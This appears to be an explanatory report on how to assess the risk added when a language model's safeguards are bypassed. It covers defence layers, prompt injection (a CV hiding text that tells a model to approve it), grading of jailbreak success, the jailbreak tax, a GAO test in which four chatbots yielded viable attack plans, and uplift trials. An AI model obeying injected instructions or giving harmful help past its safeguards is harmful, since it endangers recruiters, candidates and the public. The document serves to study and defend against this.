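# Assessing the risk when a language model's safeguards are bypassed

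## Safeguards, bypasses and what a risk assessment asks

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on other computer systems. The same abilities can help someone who is planning a cyberattack or a poisoning, so developers add safeguards meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting the model that gets past those safeguards. Assessing the risk of a jailbreak means working out what it lets someone do that they could not do before, how bad the result could be, and how likely that result is.

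Safeguards fail often enough to make bypasses a practical concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, cites one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It adds that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that probably no model can withstand every jailbreak. If that is right, developers and governments learn very little from knowing that a jailbreak exists, and they have to judge each one by its consequences.

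### The layers around a deployed model

The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. The definition covers several quite different measures. Anthropic names four for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

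In safety training, which happens before release, the developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline and rewards the answers that human raters prefer, or that other AI systems prefer when they apply a set of written principles. The model then declines harmful requests on its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, states that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place. A model that declines to explain a poison may still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak gives access to it. Some developers therefore also filter dangerous material out of the training data. This works only partly, because much of the same biology and chemistry is also used in medicine, and because a model can sometimes piece together what the filter removed.

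Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the requests a language model receives and the answers it gives. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier checks every request and rejects the harmful ones. If a request passes, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together. Either classifier can block the exchange, and it logs the incident when it does.

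Access rules determine who may use a model and what the model may access. A developer can check users' identities, limit a less restricted version to vetted researchers, or run the model in an environment without access to the open internet. These rules do not depend on detecting harmful requests.

Monitoring comes last, after the user has received the answer, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer but does limit how many follow. Software and staff search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. The developer also retrains the model and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

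Engineers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the hole in the next. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would pass all three. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a request that gets past the model's own safeguards may get past a classifier for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing the layers both separately and together, because layers that work in isolation can still fail in combination.

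A report of a jailbreak is incomplete unless it identifies which layers of safeguards failed. If only the safety training failed, a classifier may still block the answer. If the classifiers failed too, the user gets the answer, but the developer can still trace and close the user's account. Someone who gets in under a false identity has bypassed the access rules without misleading the model.

This distinction became the subject of a public dispute shortly after Fable 5 launched. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the demonstration had not got past the safety classifiers. Both parties could be right, because a person can talk a model out of its trained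 refusals in an exchange that the classifiers were not meant to block. Anthropic's argument therefore leaves open whether the safety training held.

### Four things called a jailbreak

People use the word "jailbreak" for at least four situations, and the attacker and the victim change from one to the next.

In a jailbreak in the strict sense, the attacker is the user, who has an account or is using someone else's, and who uses the model as a tool. The people at risk are mostly others, such as the owner of a computer network or the target of a fraud. Occasionally the user is harmed, as when a person in distress obtains advice that the safeguards should have blocked.

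In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on somebody else's behalf, and needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The attack harms the recruiter, who is the model's user, and the better candidate who loses the place. It is possible because language models process a prompt as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data.

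People have confused prompt injection with jailbreaking for years. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. Blue41, a site at the university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, so a single attack can be both. It is more useful for an assessor to know that better safety training may not protect the recruiter, since "approve this candidate" is not a harmful request.

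An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An attacker can therefore remove its safeguards by altering the parameters until the trained refusals disappear, rather than by prompting. The developer's classifiers, access rules and monitoring do not operate on the attacker's own computer either. Third parties are at risk, as they are from an ordinary jailbreak, but the developer cannot see the misuse, ban the user or force a repair on copies already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible for that reason. They also estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an attacker can obtain a model not far behind the frontier.

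Lastly, the model may have had no safeguard to bypass and simply answered a plain request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined what developers had published about ten widely downloaded open-weight models. For six, the developers had described at least briefly how they curated the training data, and none mentioned training that makes safeguards hard to remove. Developers may use measures they don't document, but an outsider has no grounds for assuming that they do.

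Some gaps in a model's safeguards are deliberate. Anthropic does not intend its cybersecurity classifiers to block debugging, malware analysis or questions about historical vulnerabilities. It also does not try to stop users from extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes those itself. A user who obtains one of these answers may report a jailbreak, but the policy allows the answer, and the user may simply have asked for it without being an attacker in the usual sense. The policy may be a bad one, and it may expose third parties to the same harm as a bypass would, but the remedy is to change the policy rather than repair a defence.

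### Risk, baseline and a lock that anyone can pick

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also weighs the scale and probability of a harm when deciding whether to release a model. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

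The figure that matters for a jailbreak is a difference. Attackers already have search engines, other models and existing tools, and what they could do with these is the baseline. If *p*₀ is the probability of the harm without the jailbreak, *p*₁ the probability with it, and *S* the severity, then the added risk is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

provided that the jailbreak leaves the severity unchanged. Where it also makes the harm worse, one compares *p*₁*S*₁ with *p*₀*S*₀. Clymer and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a whole product, comparing the expected harm once an AI assistant is on the market, safeguards included, with the expected harm if nobody had released it.

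The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what other tools can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a model had found it that month, before any other tool, the company would rate the jailbreak as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the company would rate the same output at zero.

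A door lock can illustrate three further terms. Suppose a common type of lock can be opened with a hairpin, and a hospital uses it on both a broom cupboard and its drug store. A threat model is an account of who would exploit the weakness, what they want and the steps they would take to get it. It is hard to write one for the cupboard, but one for the drug store might describe a thief who can walk onto the ward at night and knows a buyer. Exposure is what someone can reach once the door is open, such as the mops in the cupboard or the opioids in the drug store. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for other precautions, such as a camera in the corridor and a safe inside the store. If the drug store also has a window that never shuts, being able to open the lock adds almost nothing to what the thief could already do.

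The threat model for a language model has to be just as specific. Clymer and colleagues use a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards that make this novice give up might barely delay a state intelligence service, so an estimate of residual risk applies only to the attackers in its threat model.

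A model's exposure is the data, tools and permissions it can reach in a given deployment. An assistant that reads its owner's mail and can make payments exposes much more than a chatbot that only writes text, and David C advises designers to plan as if the attacker could use the assistant's tools directly. He expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can eliminate, and concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

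### The technique, the model and the deployed system

"How risky is this jailbreak?" sounds like one question, but it can have three objects.

Researchers studying a bypass technique ask how many kinds of harmful request it unblocks, how much skill it takes and whether it works on other models. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that were probably harmless anyway, from narrow ones, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful requests. Researchers studying the model ask what it could do for an attacker if every safeguard failed. Those studying the deployed system, which is the model together with its classifiers, access rules, tools and users, ask what can go wrong in that setting. The model and the system need separate assessments because the same model can be deployed with different safeguards. For example,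 Anthropic offered one underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

How well a bypass works doesn't determine how much risk it adds. A universal jailbreak for a small, outdated model is technically impressive but adds little risk, because the model can provide hardly anything that a search engine can't. A narrow, unreliable technique deserves more attention if it lets people use a model to find serious flaws in widely used software. The same prompt may also work in one product and fail in another built on the same model, because only the second has an output classifier.

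Disputes are hard to settle when the parties are assessing different things. After a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic based its argument on what the technique had produced, which weaker models could match. The US government's export controls, however, applied to the models themselves.

### From a bypass to a harm

Whatever the object, an assessment of misuse follows the same chain. Somebody finds a bypass and uses it. The model produces output that is correct and complete enough to use. That output gives the person a capability beyond the baseline. The person acts on it, and the action does harm. Since each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

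P(harm) = P(bypass found and used) × P(usable output) × P(capability gained) × P(action taken) × P(harm done)

where each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chain can break anywhere. The answer may contain an error that a novice cannot spot, or repeat what a textbook already offers. The would-be attacker may lose interest or fail to obtain materials, and the target may have repaired the flaw in the meantime. With invented figures, if each of the four later steps succeeds half the time, one bypass in sixteen ends in harm. How much harm is a separate estimate, and for rare catastrophes it can dominate the result.

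In other situations, fewer steps lie between the bypass and the harm. After a prompt injection, the model itself may take the harmful action, without an attacker present at the time. When the user is the person at risk, reading the answer may be enough to cause harm.

Most published tests cover the early steps from a bypass to harm, because researchers can count how often testers get a harmful answer but cannot safely observe what happens next. Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper because the results of even large testing exercises "can be difficult to connect to real world decisions".

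## Whether a bypass produces output that is harmful and usable

An answer obtained by bypassing a model's safeguards may be useless to someone who acts on it. Published results often don't distinguish usable answers from useless ones. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that produce a harmful answer, but researchers have variously used "harmful" to mean that the model did not refuse, that the answer was on a forbidden subject, or that the answer was correct and complete enough to act on.

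A bypass can produce an answer that is on topic but unusable. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer had forbidden its model to explain how to bake sourdough bread, and a user got past the safeguards. The model's answer gives quantities of flour, water and salt, with instructions to knead the dough, let it rest for an hour and bake it for forty minutes at 230°C. The model has not refused, and the answer is clearly about baking sourdough. But it leaves out the starter, the live culture that makes the dough rise, so anyone who follows it will get a dense, flat loaf. Whether the answer is usable depends partly on the reader, because an experienced baker would notice the omission and correct it, while a beginner, who needs the recipe most, probably wouldn't.

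If a test produced a hundred answers like this one, a researcher who counted every non-refusal as a success would report an attack success rate of 100%, while one who checked whether the answers could be used to bake the bread would report 0%.

### How automated judges decide

Researchers who study jailbreaks often have thousands of answers to grade, and experts are slow and expensive, so they usually use software. In early studies, they searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a success. Some used classifiers built to detect toxic language, but these can flag abusive answers that are no help and miss dangerous ones that are polite. Most researchers now give the request and the answer to a second language model and have it grade the answer.

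StrongREJECT (2024) was an early attempt to measure usefulness as well as compliance. Its judge model gives a refusal a score of zero. It rates any other answer for how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. This improved on checking only for refusals, but neither rating requires the answer to be correct. The recipe without a starter could score well, because it is specific and most people would find it convincing.

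JADES (2025) divides the task up. It splits the forbidden request into sub-questions and gives each a weight, finds the sentences in the answer that bear on each one, scores them on a five-level scale, and adds up the weighted scores. For the sourdough request, with invented weights, the sub-questions might be what makes the dough rise (0.5), the proportions of the other ingredients (0.2) and how to bake the loaf (0.3). The faulty recipe scores 0 on the rising and full marks on the rest:

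0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5

Under JADES's published thresholds, an answer that scores below 0.25 is a failure, one above 0.75 is a full success, and anything between is a partial success. Studies that need a yes-or-no result use only the lower threshold, so the brick counts as a successful jailbreak. A weighted sum only deducts points for a missing step, but in many practical tasks one missing step ruins the result.

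*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges, including these two, on answers that people had already labelled. Five of the judges need a language model to do the grading. Mu gave all five the same model, so that differences in their results would come from the grading procedure, and used one without safety training because ordinary models sometimes refuse to grade harmful material. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own classifier, which its developers trained to recognise specified harmful behaviours.

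JailbreakQR contains 400 responses from four older models, and three people graded each response as failed, partly successful or successful. JADES agreed with them on 92.3% of the responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. Mu counted partial successes as successes, so these figures measure how well the judges recognise responses that give at least some help, not responses that a person could act on.

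The other set, JailMeter-Eva, is harder. It leaves out refusals and consists of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, of which people had labelled 73 as successful. A judge that called every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time, so overall agreement says little here. It is more informative to convert Mu's percentages back into numbers of answers:

| Judge | Answers counted as successes | Human label agrees | Human label disagrees | Successes missed |
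|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict from a judge model, and is wrong about more than a third of the answers it flags. Its attack success rate is still 26%, close to the 22% from human labels, because the false alarms and missed successes partly cancel out. Such a judge may be accurate enough for a researcher who only wants to compare average rates, but not for a developer who has to decide whether one reported jailbreak is serious, since the verdict on that answer may well be wrong.

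False alarms matter more as models get safer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are really harmful and an automated judge wrongly flags 5.8% of the harmless ones, the rate for JADES on JailbreakQR and the lowest reported on that dataset. The judge will add about 57 false successes to the 20 real ones, so a true attack success rate of 2% will be measured as nearly 8%. Anyone who reports a very low rate from an automated judge should have people check the flagged answers.

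The ranking deserves some caution. The same team developed JADES and JailbreakQR, so both may reflect the same idea of what counts as a success. JADES's lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence, because a rival team assembled those answers. Both sets of answers are in English and fairly small. The human labels come from people reading the answers, so both the annotators and the software can count an answer as a success when it contains a mistake that a reader would not catch.

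### From a single answer to a probability

Even a perfect judge can grade only the answers it receives. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a single request has an enormous number of possible answers, some much more likely than others. One recorded refusal therefore doesn't show that the model would refuse the same request every time.

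Two papers from October 2026 propose measuring the rest. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the harmful reachability of a request as the total probability of all the harmful answers that the model could give to it within a set length:

*H*(*x*) = sum of *p*(*y* | *x*) over every answer *y* that the judge counts as harmful

where *x* is the request and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces *y* in reply. In the example with which they introduce the idea, the likeliest answer is a refusal, but the harmful alternatives together have a probability of 0.28. The usual test would record this request as safe.

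The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones. Kapoor and colleagues therefore build a tree of the likelier continuations, keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, and a judge labels the text at the end of each branch. The result omits the discarded branches, so it tends to understate the true probability of a harmful answer. If the tree keeps 95% of the probability at each step, it is guaranteed to cover only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the total after 20 steps.

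The team applied the method to four small open-weight models and 100 harmful requests. When each model gave its most likely answer, all four had an attack success rate of 0%, but their reachability ranged from 0.004 for two Qwen models to 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about fifty times as high. The team then tried 18 known bypass prompts on every request. For these three models, every request eventually drew a harmful answer with at least one of the prompts, so the attack success rate rose to 100% and again failed to distinguish them. Reachability rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models and to 0.78 for Mistral. The Qwen models looked much safer than Mistral under plain requests but were more exposed under attack, so a low figure for plain requests doesn't show that a model will be safe after a bypass.

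Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, estimate risk from how an answer begins. They take the 100 most likely first tokens, sample 100 answers that start with each, and record what share the judge counts as harmful. They then weight these shares by the probability of each first token to get the risk from the model as it stands. If nine in ten answers begin with a token that never leads to harm, and the tenth begins with one that leads to harm 80% of the time, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. An unweighted average indicates how many safe first tokens remain if the developer tries to steer the model away from the dangerous ones.

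Both methods are attractive for risk assessment because they can detect a weakness before anyone has seen a harmful answer. This matters because an attacker who can send the same request repeatedly will eventually receive some of the unlikely replies. But both methods need the model's internal probabilities, which an outsider can get for an open-weight model but usually not for a commercial one. They also still depend on a judge's yes or no for each answer. Zhou and Wang's judge looks for attempted compliance, so it would accept a sourdough recipe that left out the starter. The methods therefore estimate how often the model goes along with a request, but not whether its answer would work.

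### The jailbreak tax

A bypass can also make the model less capable, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A prompt elaborate enough to get past the safeguards may be hard for the model to follow, which would make its answer worse. If the loss were large and dependable, it would be a kind of accidental safeguard, because an attacker who got past the defences would reach a much less capable model.

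Measuring the tax requires questions with known answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used five sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about biology and laboratory work, as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The team gave five Claude models the questions, first plainly and then inside each of 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, including government institutes and outside researchers whom Anthropic pays for reports. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, on the grounds that a determined attacker would do the same.

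The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal score that a model loses when jailbroken. A model that usually answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only 40 when jailbroken, has lost a third of its score, or 20 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% of its score on average (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) at maximum thinking effort, the setting that allows it the most reasoning before it answers. Weaker models often failed to understand the altered prompt, while stronger ones had less trouble.

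To an attacker, though, how much capability a jailbreak removes matters less than how much remains. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On four of them, it scored within a few points of its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, which was also not jailbroken. These results suggest that the jailbreak sets an attacker back by roughly one model release.

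Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on the jailbreak tax to show that a bypassed model is too impaired to be dangerous. One reason is that the loss shrinks in stronger models, whose misuse would be most serious. Another is that attackers don't have to use an average jailbreak. Against 25 harmful biology requests, the most effective jailbreak in the study evaded Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. It lowered the score by less than 5%, and by 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifiers, so the average loss of 7.7% largely describes attacks that would have failed anyway.

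The team also tested whether prompts that were better at evading the classifiers degraded the answers more, a trade-off that might help defenders. They found no such trade-off for the strongest jailbreak.

This is good evidence against counting on the tax, but it doesn't show that the tax has gone. Losses were larger on questions that call for reasoning than on those that call for recall, with averages across all the models of 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five sets of questions. In their preliminary test of a many-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had left without its usual refusals lost 40% on average. Someone who wants help with a long project may therefore lose considerably more than the headline figure.

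Exam questions are also a limited stand-in because a model that chooses the right option in a biology quiz may still give a vague or partial answer to an openly harmful request. The study measures how much ability survives the bypass, but not how much of that ability the model uses in a harmful answer.

### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

To find out whether an answer would work, someone has to check it against the real world. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to do this in a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, describes the results.

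The investigators randomly assigned two of the four platforms to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, adds details of the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They began with prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised. They had agreed to end each test as soon as the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

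Each of the four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed material or suspended an account along the way, but the GAO states that common techniques were enough to get round these measures.

The investigators then took the output to experts, who according to Brinsa included a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. The investigators also located the materials that the platforms had suggested, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited some of the proposed sites. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, a director at the GAO, said the experts had confirmed that the devices would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. These checks come much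 closer to testing whether an answer is usable than anything an automated judge does. The conclusion is still expert opinion, because the GAO built nothing, and it acknowledged that it could not verify every step.

The GAO called the information viable for planning an attack, which, by the definition that Brinsa quotes, means that someone who based a plan on it could probably carry the plan out. The attack might still fail because of the police, the weather or the attacker's own mistakes. A viable plan could also contain errors. For example, one platform proposed attacking a convention centre on a date when no event was taking place there.

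The test gives little evidence of how often this would happen. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran it once on each platform. All four attempts succeeded, which shows that the result was possible on each product at the time, but four attempts are too few to estimate a rate. They also don't support a ranking of the platforms, because no platform faced both scenarios and the GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models in its reply, and all four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the spring.

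It is also unclear how well the result applies to real beginners. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI, but they were professionals, and the GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. They could also call a bomb squad commander to check whether an answer was right, while a novice would have no safe way to check.

OpenAI's reply shows that the result depends on whether one scores single answers or whole conversations. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of just under 1%. The GAO scored the whole conversation and obtained information for an attack. The three bad answers may have contained all the important information, or the plan may have emerged only from combining answers that were each acceptable. The count alone doesn't show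 which. All six automated judges in Mu's comparison grade one request and one answer at a time, so in the second case they could pass every message even though the conversation produced a usable plan.

According to the GAO's summary, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. All four of the GAO's tests used a chatbot, so the GAO estimated the time saved rather than measuring it against investigators working without one.

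## Capability gain: what a bypass adds to what an attacker already has

Capability gain, which many researchers call uplift, is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the bypassed model and what the same attacker achieves with the baseline. One form of gain is saved time, such as the time the GAO estimated its investigators had saved. The gain may also be a better chance of success or the ability to attack a harder target.

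Researchers report gains as ratios or as differences, and the two measures can rank the same gains differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The novice's gain is larger as a ratio (2 versus 1.5), but the expert's is larger as a difference (10 percentage points versus 0.1). Added risk depends on the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, so readers can't judge it from a headline such as "four times more likely" without the baseline rate.

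### Marginal risk

In AI, the idea draws heavily on an argument about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief that recommended judging such models against closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a method. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models relative to existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point.

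Researchers have disagreed sharply about the risk of open models. One explanation is that two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same answer when only one of them accounts for what an attacker could already find without the model. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet.

The method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, establishes how much of the harm happens already, and describes existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of extra risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study can't show an increase in risk on its own, though it isn't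 necessarily wrong.

The method gives different results for different kinds of misuse. The team judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models tuned to a particular person now let people without expertise produce them, and some of these models ran on a phone.

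The argument also applies to jailbreaks if one asks what the bypass adds rather than what the release adds. The main difference is that a developer can often fix a bypass, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. The method still does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The same subtraction explains why Anthropic rates its hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak as serious in December 2021 and at zero today. Log4Shell was a flaw in a free component that a great many programs used to record events, and it let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. For 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the whole discovery counts as gain. Today a scanner can find it too, so there is no gain. Under the severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, a zero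 for capability gain ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak in the lowest category.

The capability gain from the jailbreak is zero, but someone who finds an unrepaired copy of the component today could still use the flaw to do a great deal of damage. A free scanner would have led that person to the same copy, so blocking the jailbreak would not have prevented the damage.

This example depends heavily on the assumption about 2021, which a real assessor would struggle to confirm because an intelligence service might have already found the flaw and kept it secret. Assessors can list public tools but only guess at private ones, so they may overestimate the gain to the most capable attackers. The baseline also differs between attackers. A trusted partner with access to Claude Mythos 5 would gain almost nothing by bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5, because the underlying model is the same.

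Anthropic also lowers the score when a technique produces many answers and only some are right. If a list of a hundred suspected flaws contains three real ones, it helps an expert who can tell which three, but a novice would still lack the judgement to pick them out, which the model was supposed to supply.

### How researchers measure the gain

The most direct way to measure capability gain is a controlled trial. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well the groups do. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model. But trials are slow. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one trial organiser reported that setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that AI companies launched four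 new frontier models while it was running.

In most published trials, the control group can use the internet but not AI, which is roughly what an attacker had before chatbots. This is a sensible way to measure what AI adds, but it can overstate what a bypass adds, because the model may already help a lot with its safeguards working. To isolate the bypass's effect, a trial would need a third group that used the safeguarded model.

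Developers also ask experts to judge the gain. In spring 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists work with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected users, on scenarios involving catastrophic biological weapons. The specialists rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The median rating was 2, meaning it gave specific information that saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, the highest rating it received.

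Such ratings are quick to collect and can cover questions that no trial could safely test, but they are opinions. Several of Anthropic's specialists observed that the model helped users most in the fields they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

The easiest method is to give the same task to weaker models that anyone can use. If they also succeed, the bypass has added little. Anthropic uses this test to decide which searches for software flaws Fable 5 should refuse, and aims to block those that other widely available models could not easily match. It made a similar comparison when it defended Fable 5 in June 2026. The comparison is fair only if both models start with the same information. Testers will underestimate the gain if they show the weaker model the faulty lines of code that the stronger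 model had to find for itself.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

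The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, based on a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

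The trial's AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This makes the trial useful for judging jailbreaks, because the group had roughly what an attacker would have after a bypass that didn't reduce the quality of the model's answers.

The main test was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Very few people in either group completed all three.

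| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

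The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. The team chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the test they had registered in advance.

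The records suggest that the models did not help more because they made mistakes that novices could not recognise. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Between week two and the last week, the AI group's opinion of the models' help fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

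The trial also measured the baseline, which had previously been guesswork. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. The organiser writing for METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk as a result.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A gain in such a trial does not imply an equal increase in danger, because someone who can do the laboratory work still has to obtain materials and carry out an attack, and the trial did not include those steps.

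### What newer models change

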